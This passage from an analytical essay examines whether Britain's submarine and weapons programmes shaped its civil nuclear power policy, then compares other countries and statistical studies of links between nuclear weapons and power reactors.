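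In *Military interests are pushing new nuclear power*, Stirling and Johnstone (2024) interpret the three-volume study as "effectively" warning that the submarine industry would become unaffordable if Britain phased out civil nuclear power. This goes well beyond the first volume's main recommendations. None of them concerns power stations, and the ministry could carry out all of them through its own contracts and alliances.

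Ministers gave energy reasons for changing their policy on nuclear power. The UK government's January 2006 consultation, *Our Energy Challenge*, asked how to secure clean and affordable energy for the long term. In 2007 the government argued that excluding nuclear power would leave Britain with fewer sources of electricity and a greater risk of missing its carbon goal, according to World Nuclear News' *'Practical but radical' UK energy policies*. The government confirmed the change in its January 2008 white paper, citing the same concerns about climate and security of supply.

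Circumstances had changed enough to make these reasons credible. Britain became a net importer of gas in 2004, after years of self-sufficiency from the North Sea, and gas prices then rose steeply. In 2005 the European Union opened a carbon market, which made it more expensive to burn gas and coal. In January 2006 Russia briefly cut gas supplies to Ukraine, which alarmed governments across Europe. Nuclear stations produced nearly a fifth of Britain's electricity, and all but one were due to close by 2023.

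The first of Britain's four Trident submarines entered service in 1993 with a planned life of about 25 years, and the government expected a replacement to take about 17 years to design and build. Britain's civilian reactors were ageing at the same time, so decisions about both would have come up in the same few years even if neither had affected the other.

Some of the government's actions in those years are hard to reconcile with a plan to protect British reactor engineering. In 2006 state-owned British Nuclear Fuels sold Westinghouse, which it had bought in 1999, to Toshiba for $5.4 billion. In 2008 ministers left the funding and construction of new stations to energy companies, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power is 'vital' to Britain*. Companies then proposed French, American, Japanese and Chinese designs. Building a foreign design still employs British welders, inspectors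 and safety specialists, whom a submarine yard might later hire, but it provides little work for British reactor designers.

### "Masked" costs

A submarine reactor needs a large design team for a few years and a much smaller one for the next decade or two. In the quiet years the Ministry of Defence can pay specialists to stay, or let them leave and try to replace them later. Civil nuclear projects can also keep these specialists employed without the ministry paying for it.

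In a 2007 report, an executive at BAE Systems, which builds Britain's submarines, called for military costs to be "masked" behind civil programmes, according to Stirling and Johnstone. The word "masked", the most quoted in this debate, suggests a reason to hide the connection. However, BAE had an obvious interest in finding someone else to share its customer's costs. Stirling and Johnstone describe the government as "coy" on the subject, so their claim that ministers adopted the idea is an inference.

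In November 2008 the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, published its review of the submarine replacement programme. The office reported that the Ministry of Defence assumed the submarine industry would remain sustainable and the cost of supporting it would not fall directly on the new programme. This left open who would pay. The simpler explanation is that the defence budget would cover the cost, since it was already funding Astute submarines at the same yard, though electricity customers are another possibility.

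An internal Ministry of Defence report from 2014 is better evidence, because the ministry was not trying to win a contract or persuade the public. Campaigners and researchers know of it only through a freedom of information release. Stirling and Johnstone say it showed "starkly" how the decline of nuclear power erodes military nuclear skills. If they are right, defence officials believed the civilian and military industries were linked. We cannot tell from the report whether energy ministers acted on that belief.

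Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors, used the argument openly in 2017 while seeking government support for a small civil reactor. It said a civil programme would "relieve the Ministry of Defence of the burden of developing and retaining skills". Engineering bodies, universities and trade unions had made similar appeals to parliamentary committees for years.

A government or industry document is weak evidence that military needs shaped energy policy if its author would probably have written it anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that submarines influenced energy policy. Suppose also that Rolls-Royce was 90 per cent likely to use the defence argument if they did, and 80 per cent likely if they did not. Its report would then raise that chance only to 53 per cent. A private note in which an energy minister weighed up the submarines would be far stronger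 evidence. If the chance of finding such a note was 30 per cent if submarines influenced policy and 3 per cent if they did not, finding one would raise the chance from 50 to 91 per cent.

The Sussex researchers have not produced a note of that kind. They reported in 2016 that official energy documents did not acknowledge the military pressure at all, and they thought this made the pressure more important to investigate. But one would also expect the documents to leave out the pressure if it had little effect.

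Auditors and MPs came closest to the question in 2017, when they examined the contract for Hinkley Point C. The National Audit Office criticised the deal as expensive and risky for consumers. It also found that the government increasingly emphasised strategic benefits that it had not quantified, had little control over and had no plan to secure.

That autumn Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, prompted by evidence from Stirling and Johnstone, asked Stephen Lovegrove, the head of the Ministry of Defence, about military links. He had previously run the energy department and overseen negotiations on the contract. He said that submarine and warhead work gave Britain an opportunity to build up its nuclear skills, but that this would not happen "by accident" and would need concerted government action.

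Stirling and Johnstone treat this answer as an admission, and it does confirm that a senior official saw the benefit. But the government had signed the Hinkley contract a year earlier, and the official, who was best placed to know about both sides, described joint action as something still to be arranged. Together with the auditors' finding that there was no plan, this suggests that defence skills were at most a welcome extra in the Hinkley decision.

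Later government statements were more open about the link. In 2018 an energy minister called the distinction between civil and military nuclear work artificial and said the Ministry of Defence should be more involved. In January 2024 the government's roadmap for civil nuclear power promised to "identify opportunities to align" civil and military work "across government". Two months later a defence paper on the nuclear deterrent described shared plans for recruitment and training. The government and industry promised at least £763 million for skills by 2030.

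Stirling and Johnstone wrote after the January roadmap that the government had "finally admitted" the military interest. Ministers had acknowledged that the civil and military nuclear sectors share workers and suppliers, and that planning for them together could save money. Joint planning would be sensible in any country that had already decided to have both, so the acknowledgement does not mean that Britain builds power stations because it has submarines.

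### Joint policy in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the British government set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, under the economist John Fingleton, to review the rules for both civil and defence nuclear work. One regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, already licenses power stations, the submarine yard at Barrow and the warhead laboratory at Aldermaston. The taskforce reported that November and made 47 recommendations for faster and cheaper regulation.

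Stirling and Johnstone complain in Policy Brief that the taskforce took the government's commitment to civil and defence nuclear power "as given" and never compared reactors with other sources of energy. That is accurate, but the taskforce's job was to review regulation. The complaint is more relevant to ministers, who have treated the review as part of the case for expansion. In the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out its planned laws, the government promised a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation covering both sectors. Andy Burnham has continued that policy since replacing Keir Starmer as prime minister.

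The UK government wants to finish its overhaul of nuclear regulation by the end of 2027, cut reactor design assessments to two years, and have 24 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, Bradstock (2026) reported in *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*. Regulators told ministers in September how they would speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). But by the end of that month, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, according to Wangmo (2026) in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*.

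The government is also spending £65.6 million to train more than 500 doctoral students across civil and defence nuclear work, and the first of four groups starts in the 2026–27 academic year. Ministers gave these figures to Parliament, according to nuclear-news' *Defence nuclear push targets twenty-two thousand apprentices* (2026). But the Ministry of Defence has set aside much more, £290 million up to 2029–30, for its own nuclear workforce. It aims to create about 22,000 defence nuclear apprenticeships in the decade to 2034–35.

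Defence is now a very large customer. Its nuclear programme expects to spend an average of more than £10 billion a year through British suppliers over ten years, according to Allison (2026), in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending*. Building Sizewell C should cost about £3 billion a year on average until 2039. In 2005 RAND was considering how to keep designers busy when there was too little work, but today the defence and civilian sectors both have plenty of work and too few people. A new power station may therefore take engineers away from the submarine programme.

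In *The Nuclear State*, published by the London think tank Policy Exchange, Barlow (2026) argues that civil and defence nuclear programmes depend on the same workers, research, suppliers and waste expertise, and that planning them separately makes them compete for scarce workers and gives suppliers confusing signals about future orders. Barlow wants the law to require joint plans in these areas, with boards that can settle disputes, but opposes a single nuclear ministry, arguing that submarines belong with defence strategy and power stations with the rest of the electricity system. The Policy Exchange commission behind the work includes a director of EDF and the head of the Nuclear Industry Association, so it is not neutral about whether Britain should build reactors.

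Barlow's description of government is a problem for the Sussex argument. Civil and defence nuclear officials "rarely interact unless forced to by circumstance". Britain has also completed only one of the more than twenty reactors that governments and companies have proposed since 1980. If the need for submarines had been driving energy policy for two decades, officials would probably have coordinated more closely and Britain would probably have built more power stations. The Sussex researchers can answer that their theory does not require coordination, but it is harder for them to explain why such a powerful interest has led to so few reactors.

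MPs have also explained Britain's recent nuclear policy without referring to submarines. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), they called the project "a terrible deal" for taxpayers and put its construction cost at £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. At the top of that range, consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and £12 billion more afterwards, while private investors would contribute only another £30 million. The committee blamed the deal on earlier governments' failure to build new stations, which had left Britain with little bargaining power.

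Three weeks later the energy committee backed a larger role for nuclear power and called for three investment decisions to be completed by 2029, according to nuclear-news' *MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap* (2026). Politicians can evidently want reactors for the energy system's sake, even when the terms are poor.

### The Rolls-Royce small reactor

The Rolls-Royce SMR looks like the best candidate for a civil project with a military purpose, because Rolls-Royce also makes the reactors for Britain's submarines. The SMR, or small modular reactor, is a 470-megawatt pressurised-water reactor assembled largely from factory-made sections. The government chose it in June 2025 and plans to build three at Wylfa in north Wales. If the main aim were to preserve heavy nuclear manufacturing, one would expect British firms to make the most demanding parts.

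Rolls-Royce SMR has instead turned to foreign companies for the pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the reactor core. It chose Doosan of South Korea and Škoda JS of the Czech Republic for preparatory work on the vessel and other important components, according to World Nuclear News' *Škoda JS to supply control rod drives for Rolls-Royce SMR's reactors* (2026). In September 2026 it also made Škoda JS the only supplier of the mechanisms that move the control rods in all its future reactors. Škoda JS belongs to ČEZ, the Czech power company, which owns a fifth of Rolls-Royce SMR and plans to buy several of the reactors.

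No British company bid for the vessels. Oliver (2026) reported in *The hidden reality behind Britain's homegrown nuclear age* that industry insiders called this inevitable, because few firms in the world can make such equipment and construction has to begin within five years. Ministers still want 70 per cent British content across the fleet, but the energy committee found that commitment too weakly enforceable to encourage investment in British suppliers, according to nuclear-news' *Speed up GB Energy-Nuclear investment* (2026). Some large parts will be British-made, including turbine components that Siemens Energy, a German company, will produce in Newcastle, according to World Nuclear News' *Siemens Energy to produce Rolls-Royce SMR turbines in the UK* (2026). But the turbines are on the conventional side of the plant, away from the reactor.

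In 2010 the British government cancelled an £80 million loan to Sheffield Forgemasters for a 15,000-tonne press that could have shaped parts for civil reactors and given Britain a chance to make large reactor vessels itself. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence bought the company for £2.6 million to secure steel components for submarines. It promised to invest up to £400 million over ten years, paying for new equipment from the defence budget.

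This does not rule out an interest in design skills, which Rolls-Royce stressed in 2017. British engineers will work on its small pressurised water reactor, which uses the same basic technology that drives submarines. But the investment decision for Wylfa is not due until 2029, too late to help much with the reactors for the Dreadnought submarines, which should start entering service in the early 2030s. The project could be more useful for the next class of submarines.

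The design also appeals to buyers with no nuclear submarines to support. Like ČEZ, the Swedish company Videberg Kraft chose it, selecting it in June 2026 for three reactors near Ringhals after considering 75 options over three years, according to World Nuclear News' *Swedish new nuclear project selects Rolls-Royce SMRs* (2026). Those choices make it more plausible that British ministers also saw a commercial opportunity.

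### The United States, France and Russia

American advocates have made the military argument much more openly. In 2017 the Energy Futures Initiative, a think tank founded by the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, argued in *The U.S. Nuclear Energy Enterprise* that the navy and civil power stations share many suppliers. It also argued that a weaker civil industry would leave the country with fewer trained people and less influence over other countries' nuclear programmes, and it wanted more federal support for the industry.

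The following year Donald Trump's administration considered acting on a similar argument. A leaked draft memorandum of May 2018 said that weapons, naval propulsion, enrichment and non-proliferation work all depended on a strong civil nuclear industry. It proposed using emergency powers for two years to make grid operators buy electricity from nuclear and coal stations at risk of closing. Trump publicly told the energy secretary to take immediate steps.

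The inclusion of coal stations, which do nothing for submarines, shows that the administration was looking for a legal way to rescue two struggling industries and used national security as the grounds. The plan stalled even though the president had heard the military argument, and the Pilgrim and Three Mile Island reactors closed in 2019. Most of the help that later kept other reactors open came from state subsidies and from federal payments and tax credits, which politicians justified mainly by nuclear power's low carbon emissions.

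In May 2025 Trump signed four orders on nuclear power. One set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Another required the army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028. This makes the armed forces an early customer for new reactor designs, much as the navy was in the 1950s, so in this case the military supports the civil industry.

President Emmanuel Macron of France has made the clearest statement by a head of state. On 8 December 2020 he visited the Le Creusot works of the reactor manufacturer Framatome, which forges large components for power stations. "Without civil nuclear power, no military nuclear power," he said, adding that the reverse was also true. On the same visit he announced that France's next aircraft carrier would be nuclear-powered.

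French institutions bear out much of this. The CEA designs warheads and naval reactors and also carries out civil research, and the president chairs a council that sets policy for both sectors. Barlow presents this as a model for Britain. But French nuclear power also declined under these institutions. France had closed the two Fessenheim reactors earlier in 2020, and the law then required nuclear power's share of electricity to fall from about 70 per cent to 50 per cent by 2035. Macron announced a new building programme only in February 2022, after gas prices surged. The military link existed throughout, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

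Russia put both sectors under one owner in 2007, when it created the state corporation Rosatom. Rosatom runs the country's warhead factories, civil power stations, reactor exports and nuclear icebreakers. One of its design companies, OKBM Afrikantov, develops reactors for submarines and icebreakers and is adapting an icebreaker reactor for a small power station in Yakutia, in eastern Siberia. Engineers can therefore move between military and civil work without changing employer.

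### Building submarines without new power stations

Britain has built nuclear submarines during a long gap in building nuclear power stations. Between the opening of Sizewell B in 1995 and the start of work on the first reactor at Hinkley Point C in December 2018, it started no power reactors but brought five nuclear submarines into service.

The first Astute submarine was almost five years late. The Barrow yard had lost experienced designers after finishing the previous class, and the Ministry of Defence had cut its own technical staff. In 2003 the ministry brought in Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, to help rescue the project.

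Civil reactor orders would probably not have prevented those problems. The yard struggled mainly with designing and assembling a whole submarine, including the move to computer-aided design. The reactor was the least novel part, since Astute used the same type as the Trident submarines already at sea. The yard had lacked steady submarine work, which is why Schank and colleagues emphasised scheduling so strongly.

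The next reactor, for the Dreadnought class, gives the Sussex argument more support. Rolls-Royce had to develop a new type, and the government said in 2011 that it drew on an American design. Britain may have needed that help partly because so few of its engineers had designed any reactor since the 1980s. It might have been less dependent if it had had a busy civil industry designing its own reactors, though an industry building French ones would have helped much less.

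Britain still had a civil nuclear industry throughout the 23-year gap in power station construction. Companies ran existing stations, reprocessed fuel, cleaned up old sites and trained people whom the submarine programme could recruit. The gap therefore shows that Britain could build submarines without building power stations, but not how it would have managed if the whole civil sector had closed.

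The Ministry of Defence now pays directly for most of what it needs. In January 2025 it gave Rolls-Royce a contract worth about £9 billion over eight years to design, make and support submarine reactors. Civil work could cover some of the cost of specialists and test facilities, and saving even a tenth of the contract's value would be worth more than £100 million a year. That would be enough to interest the ministry and its suppliers, but it is small compared with the cost of a power station.

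## Whether military powers build more nuclear power stations

British documents can't show whether the link between submarines and power stations is unique to Britain. If military needs keep nuclear power going, countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear submarines should build more reactors than others and be slower to give them up. Stirling and Johnstone looked for that pattern in 2018.

Stirling and Johnstone grouped countries by whether they had nuclear weapons, whether they had or wanted nuclear-powered submarines, and whether they counted as global or regional military powers. They compared these groups with the new reactors each country said it planned, using World Nuclear Association figures. Nuclear-armed states had the five largest plans: China (233 gigawatts), Russia (53), India (47.9), the United States (33.1) and Britain (17.9). Of 13 other countries with ambitious plans, 11 were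 at least regional military powers. They also claimed that no country then phasing out nuclear power had nuclear weapons, nuclear submarines or plans for either.

They called the pattern "circumstantial" and warned that many of the plans were aspirations. They used the trade body's figures to measure enthusiasm, not likely construction, and the two can differ widely. Sorge, Kemfert and colleagues (2020) noted in *Nuclear Power Worldwide* that the trade body listed more than 30 countries as emerging nuclear nations when only four of them were building a reactor.

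Ranking the plans by gigawatts also mostly ranks the countries by population. The five plans came to about 370 watts per inhabitant in Russia, 270 in Britain, 170 in China, 100 in the United States and 35 in India. The United Arab Emirates, which had no nuclear weapons and fewer than ten million people, was then building four reactors, or about 560 watts per inhabitant.

Stirling and Johnstone had a separate explanation for each country that did not fit their pattern. France planned little new construction because its fleet was already large, Germany had an unusually strong protest movement, Japan had suffered the Fukushima accident, and the UAE was in a tense region. Each explanation is reasonable, but local circumstances could equally explain the countries that do fit.

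The claim about phase-outs is weaker than it sounds. In 2018, 31 countries (counting Taiwan) had working power reactors. Seven of them had nuclear weapons, and Stirling and Johnstone listed three more, Argentina, Brazil and Iran, as working towards nuclear submarines. None of these ten was among the four phasing out nuclear power, which were Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan. But four countries picked at random from the 31 would have had a 19 per cent chance of including none of the ten.

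South Korea is a possible counterexample. During his election campaign in spring 2017, Moon Jae-in said the country needed nuclear-powered submarines, but in June, as president, he announced a gradual phase-out of nuclear power. Stirling and Johnstone could reasonably leave South Korea out because no submarine programme had been approved, but Moon evidently did not think that pursuing submarines required keeping the power stations.

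### What countries have built since 2018

None of the five countries has come close to meeting its declared plan, though such plans rarely have firm deadlines. The third column below is approximate and covers reactors connected to the grid since January 2018 plus those under construction in 2026.

| Country | Declared plan (GW) | Connected or under construction (GW) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
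| China | 233 | 72 | 31% |
| Russia | 53 | 10 | 19% |
| India | 47.9 | 7 | 15% |
| United States | 33.1 | 2 | 7% |
| Britain | 17.9 | 3 | 18% |

China's fleet has grown from about 35 gigawatts at the end of 2017 to 64, with another 42 under construction, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion*. The American figure consists of the two Vogtle reactors, started in 2013, and the British figure of Hinkley Point C, which is still under construction.

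Recent construction starts seem to support Stirling and Johnstone. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* counts 11 in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, both nuclear-armed. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* counts only one in Russia. But China accounts for so much of these totals that they show little about military powers in general. Over the past 20 years China gained about 50 reactors while the rest of the world lost about 50, according to The Ecologist's *Nuclear industry 'is fizzling out'*. Britain's fleet fell from 23 reactors to 9 in that time, even though the country has nuclear-powered submarines.

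The pattern looks stronger among Western market economies alone. By 2019 most had stopped building reactors, and Sorge and colleagues named France, Britain and the United States, all nuclear-armed, among the few exceptions. Finland, which has no nuclear weapons or submarines, was also still building. It connected its French-designed reactor at Olkiluoto to the grid in 2022, more than two years before France connected its own reactor of the same type.

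France now undermines the explanation Stirling and Johnstone gave for it. Its reactor fleet is nearly as large as it was in 2018, yet the government wants at least six more reactors. *The state of nuclear power in 2026* (Quiggin, 2026) reports that none of these had reached a final investment decision by mid-2026. Quiggin, an economist critical of nuclear power, found only one such decision, for Sizewell C, in Britain, France and the United States since they joined a 2023 pledge to triple world nuclear capacity.

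Countries without nuclear weapons are still building nuclear power stations. *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers* (Ihédate, 2026) reports that construction was under way in 11 countries at the start of 2026, five fewer than two years earlier. The 11 included Turkey, Egypt, Bangladesh and South Korea. Russia supplies the reactors in the first three and has lent most of the money for those in Egypt and Bangladesh. A nuclear-armed state's foreign policy can therefore lead to power stations in countries without nuclear weapons, and a comparison based on each country's own military status will miss this.

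No nuclear-armed state has begun a phase-out since 2018, so that part of the claim has held. But several unarmed countries have moved back towards nuclear power. South Korea dropped its phase-out in 2022. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and the lower house of Italy's parliament passed a law in June 2026 to help bring nuclear power back, according to Couture and van de Wiel (2026), in *The Nuclear Renaissance*. Taiwan closed its last reactor in 2025 and has since taken steps towards a possible return, according to nuclear-news' *World Nuclear Industry Status Report 2026 is out* (2026).

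Belgium and Italy made these changes without acquiring weapons or submarines. They more likely acted because gas prices rose after Russia invaded Ukraine and because they had committed to cutting carbon emissions. But new laws do not guarantee new power stations. Belgium still closed three reactors in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*.

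### Countries with weapons and countries with power reactors

*Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) reports that the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual survey by analysts often critical of the industry, counted 411 reactors operating in 31 countries on 1 July 2026. The survey excludes another 30 in long-term outage, 18 of them in Japan, and this exclusion accounts for most of the difference from the World Nuclear Association's total of 443. The table sorts UN members by whether they had nuclear weapons and working power reactors on that date.

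| | Power reactors | No power reactors |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | 7: Britain, China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | 2: Israel, North Korea |
| **No nuclear weapons** | 24, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and the UAE | 160, including Australia, Germany and Italy |

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (78 per cent) have power reactors, compared with 24 of the 184 others (13 per cent). However, most of the 184 are poor or small. Engineers usually advise that no single generating unit should provide more than about a tenth of a grid's capacity, because its sudden shutdown could cause a blackout. A 1,000-megawatt reactor therefore needs a grid of about 10,000 megawatts, which many countries lack.

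A large economy also makes it easier to pay for a weapons programme. Economic size is therefore a confounder. It encourages both weapons and power stations, so they tend to appear together even if neither leads to the other.

Comparing only large economies removes some of this problem. Among the G20's 19 member countries, all six with nuclear weapons have power reactors, and so do seven of the 13 without (54 per cent). Including Germany and Italy, which used to have reactors, 69 per cent of the unarmed members have used nuclear power. Turkey will raise that share when its first reactor starts. The armed states are still more likely to have reactors, but the gap is much smaller than in the full table.

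### Studies of why governments build reactors

Statistical studies can adjust for several such differences at once. In *Splitting Atoms*, Fuhrmann (2011) examined the construction of power reactors in 123 countries from 1965 to 2000, testing economic development, energy security, proliferation, supply, international norms and accidents as explanations. Having nuclear weapons made no detectable difference to construction. Fuhrmann concluded that programmes grew largely for "innocuous reasons", chiefly to meet rising energy needs and make supplies more secure.

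Neumann, Sorge and colleagues (2020) reached a different result in *Democratic quality and nuclear power*, which covered 166 countries from 1960 to 2017. Countries with at least one warhead were almost four times as likely to keep using nuclear power as not to use it at all. Less democratic countries were more likely to introduce it.

In *Failing the formative phase*, Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell (2021) thought the fourfold effect arose because Neumann and colleagues had not adjusted for the size of the economy. They studied 79 countries from 1950 to 2018, including only those that had shown interest in nuclear power and had a grid of at least 1,000 megawatts. This is still a low threshold, since a large reactor needs a grid ten times that size. They asked what made a country more likely to connect its first sizeable reactor to the grid in a given year.

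They used logistic regression, a method suited to outcomes that either happen or do not. If *p* is the chance that a country connects its first reactor that year, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the model is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic of the country, and the matching *b* measures its effect. The characteristic multiplies the odds by *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of *b*.

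Their first model divided countries into members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, members of COMECON, the Soviet trading bloc, and the rest. It also included global conditions such as oil prices and accidents. In this model, *b* for a weapons programme was 1.64, so having begun one multiplied the odds of a first reactor by about five.

The second model replaced the two blocs with more specific characteristics. Fast growth in electricity demand multiplied the odds by more than ten, and heavy dependence on imported fuel multiplied them by about three. An economy larger by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ) roughly doubled them. The weapons effect almost disappeared, with *b* falling to 0.13, which multiplies the odds by 1.1.

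Brutschin and colleagues concluded that weapons played only a minor role. They argued that the largest economies had sought the bomb as a mark of great-power status and also had the best markets for reactors. But their estimate is very uncertain. The 95 per cent range, calculated from the standard error they report, runs from about 0.3 to 4.6. The data are therefore consistent both with no effect and with a fourfold effect like the one Neumann and colleagues found.

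An appendix to the same study points the other way. Brutschin and colleagues repeated the analysis there using the year construction began instead of the year the reactor joined the grid. With the same adjustments, a weapons programme multiplied the odds by about seven, with a range of roughly 2 to 22. The main text does not discuss this result.

| Study | Outcome | Effect of weapons |
|---|---|---|
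| Fuhrmann | Building power reactors | None detected |
| Neumann and colleagues | Using nuclear power | Almost four times as likely |
| Brutschin and colleagues, by bloc | First reactor connected | Odds × 5 |
| Brutschin and colleagues, full adjustment | First reactor connected | Odds × 1.1, not significant |
| Brutschin and colleagues, full adjustment | First reactor begun | Odds × 7 |

The start of construction is the better measure of what a government wanted, since connecting a reactor to the grid also depends on money, suppliers and politics over the following years. Governments with weapons programmes may have started building earlier and finished later. Iran began its first power reactor in 1975 and connected it 36 years later, after a revolution, a war and foreign pressure on suppliers. The difference between the results for the two measures suggests that military ambition may affect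 the decision to build a reactor more than it affects whether the reactor is completed.

The result on construction is still fragile, because only about 30 countries have ever started a sizeable reactor and few of those had weapons programmes, so small coding decisions can affect it. Brutschin and colleagues exclude reactors that were small for their time, so they date Pakistan's nuclear power from a 300-megawatt unit connected in 2000 rather than a 90-megawatt one of 1972. Their data therefore place Pakistan's weapons programme before its nuclear power, although work on the smaller reactor began several years before the country's leaders decided in January 1972 to seek a bomb.

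Once size and demand are adjusted for, the correlation is weak evidence that a weapons programme makes a government keener to start a first reactor. It has very little bearing on Stirling and Johnstone's main argument, which concerns why some countries keep nuclear power after it has become expensive. Brutschin and colleagues studied only first reactors, and they accept that nuclear-armed states may have a reason to sustain an existing industry. Neumann and colleagues' result on continued use is more relevant, but it is also the most vulnerable to confounding by economic size. Better statistics may not settle the matter, because only seven nuclear-armed states have power reactors, and five of those are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

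### Countries that do not fit

Individual countries show more clearly that a state can build many nuclear power stations without having nuclear weapons or nuclear-powered submarines. Japan and South Korea built two of the world's largest reactor fleets with neither. Both import nearly all their fuel and had fast-growing demand for electricity, the conditions that mattered most in Brutschin and colleagues' model. Some Japanese politicians did, however, value the reactors as a latent deterrent, and South Korea explored a weapon in the 1970s before giving it up under American pressure. South Korea went on building reactors for decades afterwards. It gained American approval for its plan for nuclear-powered submarines only in late 2025, nearly 50 years after its first power reactor started.

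Canada had a strong civil nuclear industry in 1987, when its government proposed buying ten to twelve nuclear submarines. It dropped the plan two years later, largely because of the cost, and kept its power stations. Brazil has wanted a nuclear submarine since the 1970s. Work on its third power reactor began in the 1980s and is still unfinished.

The UAE is the clearest case of a country buying nuclear power without the technology most useful for weapons. In 2009 it ordered four reactors from South Korea and promised the United States that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess fuel. Stirling and Johnstone described its plans as "somewhat performative", but all four reactors were supplying electricity by 2024. A government worried about Iran might still value the expertise, but giving up enrichment and reprocessing suggests that the UAE was not mainly seeking a route to a bomb.

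Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no nuclear power stations. Both made plutonium in reactors obtained or built for that purpose. Their weapons programmes also made power reactors harder to buy, since exporting states generally refuse to sell to countries that do not accept full international inspection. A consortium led by the United States began building two power reactors in North Korea under a 1994 agreement to freeze its plutonium programme, then abandoned them when the agreement collapsed. In such cases, pursuing weapons reduces civil nuclear power, which weakens any overall correlation between the two.

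Germany is the largest economy to have given up nuclear power. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed a phase-out with the power companies in 2000 and made it law in 2002. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the decision in 2011 after the Fukushima accident. It closed eight of the 17 reactors that year and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The gas crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until 15 April 2023.

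Germany's nuclear exit fits Stirling and Johnstone's argument, because Germany had no warheads or naval reactors to maintain. Its shipyards build submarines driven by diesel engines and fuel cells. But the timing followed elections and an accident in Japan, and Germany had no naval reactors either in 2010, when Merkel extended the lives of its power reactors, or in 2011, when she closed them. In other work, cited by Brutschin and colleagues, Stirling and Johnstone attribute the contrast with Britain to differences in the quality of democracy. The exit also left Germany with a commercial enrichment plant at Gronau, so it ended nuclear power generation but not all the activities that matter for weapons.

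Australia plans to operate nuclear submarines without having nuclear power stations. Under the AUKUS agreement, announced with Britain and the United States in September 2021, it is due to buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build a new class in Adelaide. Its allies will supply sealed reactors with enough fuel to last the life of each submarine. Australian federal laws passed in 1998 and 1999 ban nuclear power stations, enrichment and reprocessing.

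Supporters of nuclear power saw the submarine deal as a chance to win acceptance for power reactors in Australia. Stirling and Johnstone (2021), in *Australian-UK-US nuclear submarine deal exposes civilian-military links*, quoted former prime minister Tony Abbott's prediction that reactors accepted at sea would soon be accepted on land. The Minerals Council of Australia, a mining lobby, called the deal an "incredible opportunity". Scott Morrison, then prime minister, denied that he was seeking a civil programme. The conservative opposition later proposed power reactors at seven sites before the May 2025 election, but it lost heavily, and Australia's ban on nuclear power remains.

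Stirling and Johnstone saw the deal as relief for the American and British submarine industries, which were struggling with rising costs as civil nuclear power declined. On that view, Australia would be a customer of other countries' nuclear industries rather than an exception to Stirling and Johnstone's argument. Australia has yet to operate a nuclear submarine and is sending sailors and shipyard workers to its allies for training. If the plan succeeds, it will have acquired nuclear submarines without having nuclear power stations, but only because two allies were willing to share reactors that they have hardly ever given to anyone else.

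## Whether nuclear power makes countries more likely to seek weapons

A weapons programme has at most a weak influence on whether a government builds its first power station. Diplomats have worried since the 1940s about the reverse, that power stations lead governments to seek weapons. In the 1970s Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator, called power programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". Yet for decades hardly anyone tested this belief directly. The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011) that researchers still lacked robust knowledge of how civil nuclear power relates to getting a bomb. In 2017 Miller concluded that the link is overstated.

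### Three routes and two obstacles

Civil nuclear power could lead to weapons by providing means, motive or political cover, and each route predicts a different pattern. A power programme provides trained engineers, plutonium in used fuel and perhaps an enrichment or reprocessing plant. If these make a bomb cheaper and quicker to build, countries with power programmes should start and complete weapons programmes more often.

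The motive for seeking weapons could come from officials. Sagan has argued that a country's nuclear energy establishment may gain from a bomb, for example through a bigger budget, whether or not the country needs one. If this is the motive, countries with power programmes would start more weapons programmes but would be no better at completing them.

A civilian nuclear programme gives political cover to a government that has already decided to build a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, also guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A government can therefore buy an enrichment plant and say that it needs reactor fuel, and other states will find it awkward to object. This cover should make attempts to build a bomb more likely to succeed without increasing their number.

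Miller identifies two obstacles to these routes. First, a power programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect. The power programme's managers buy from foreign firms, which gives intelligence agencies shipments to watch and people to recruit, and its reactors are large, fixed and usually open to inspectors. Second, a country caught seeking a bomb could face sanctions that cut off the fuel for its power stations. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel for light-water reactors, while 31 ran power reactors, so most of those 31 depended on foreign suppliers. Since 1978 the United States has sold nuclear goods only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992.

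A government determined to get a bomb might do better without power stations. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. The CIA missed this effort. In 1983 it found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought that the country's chance of a nuclear weapons capability by the 1990s depended critically on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor, preferably a power reactor.

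### What the counts show

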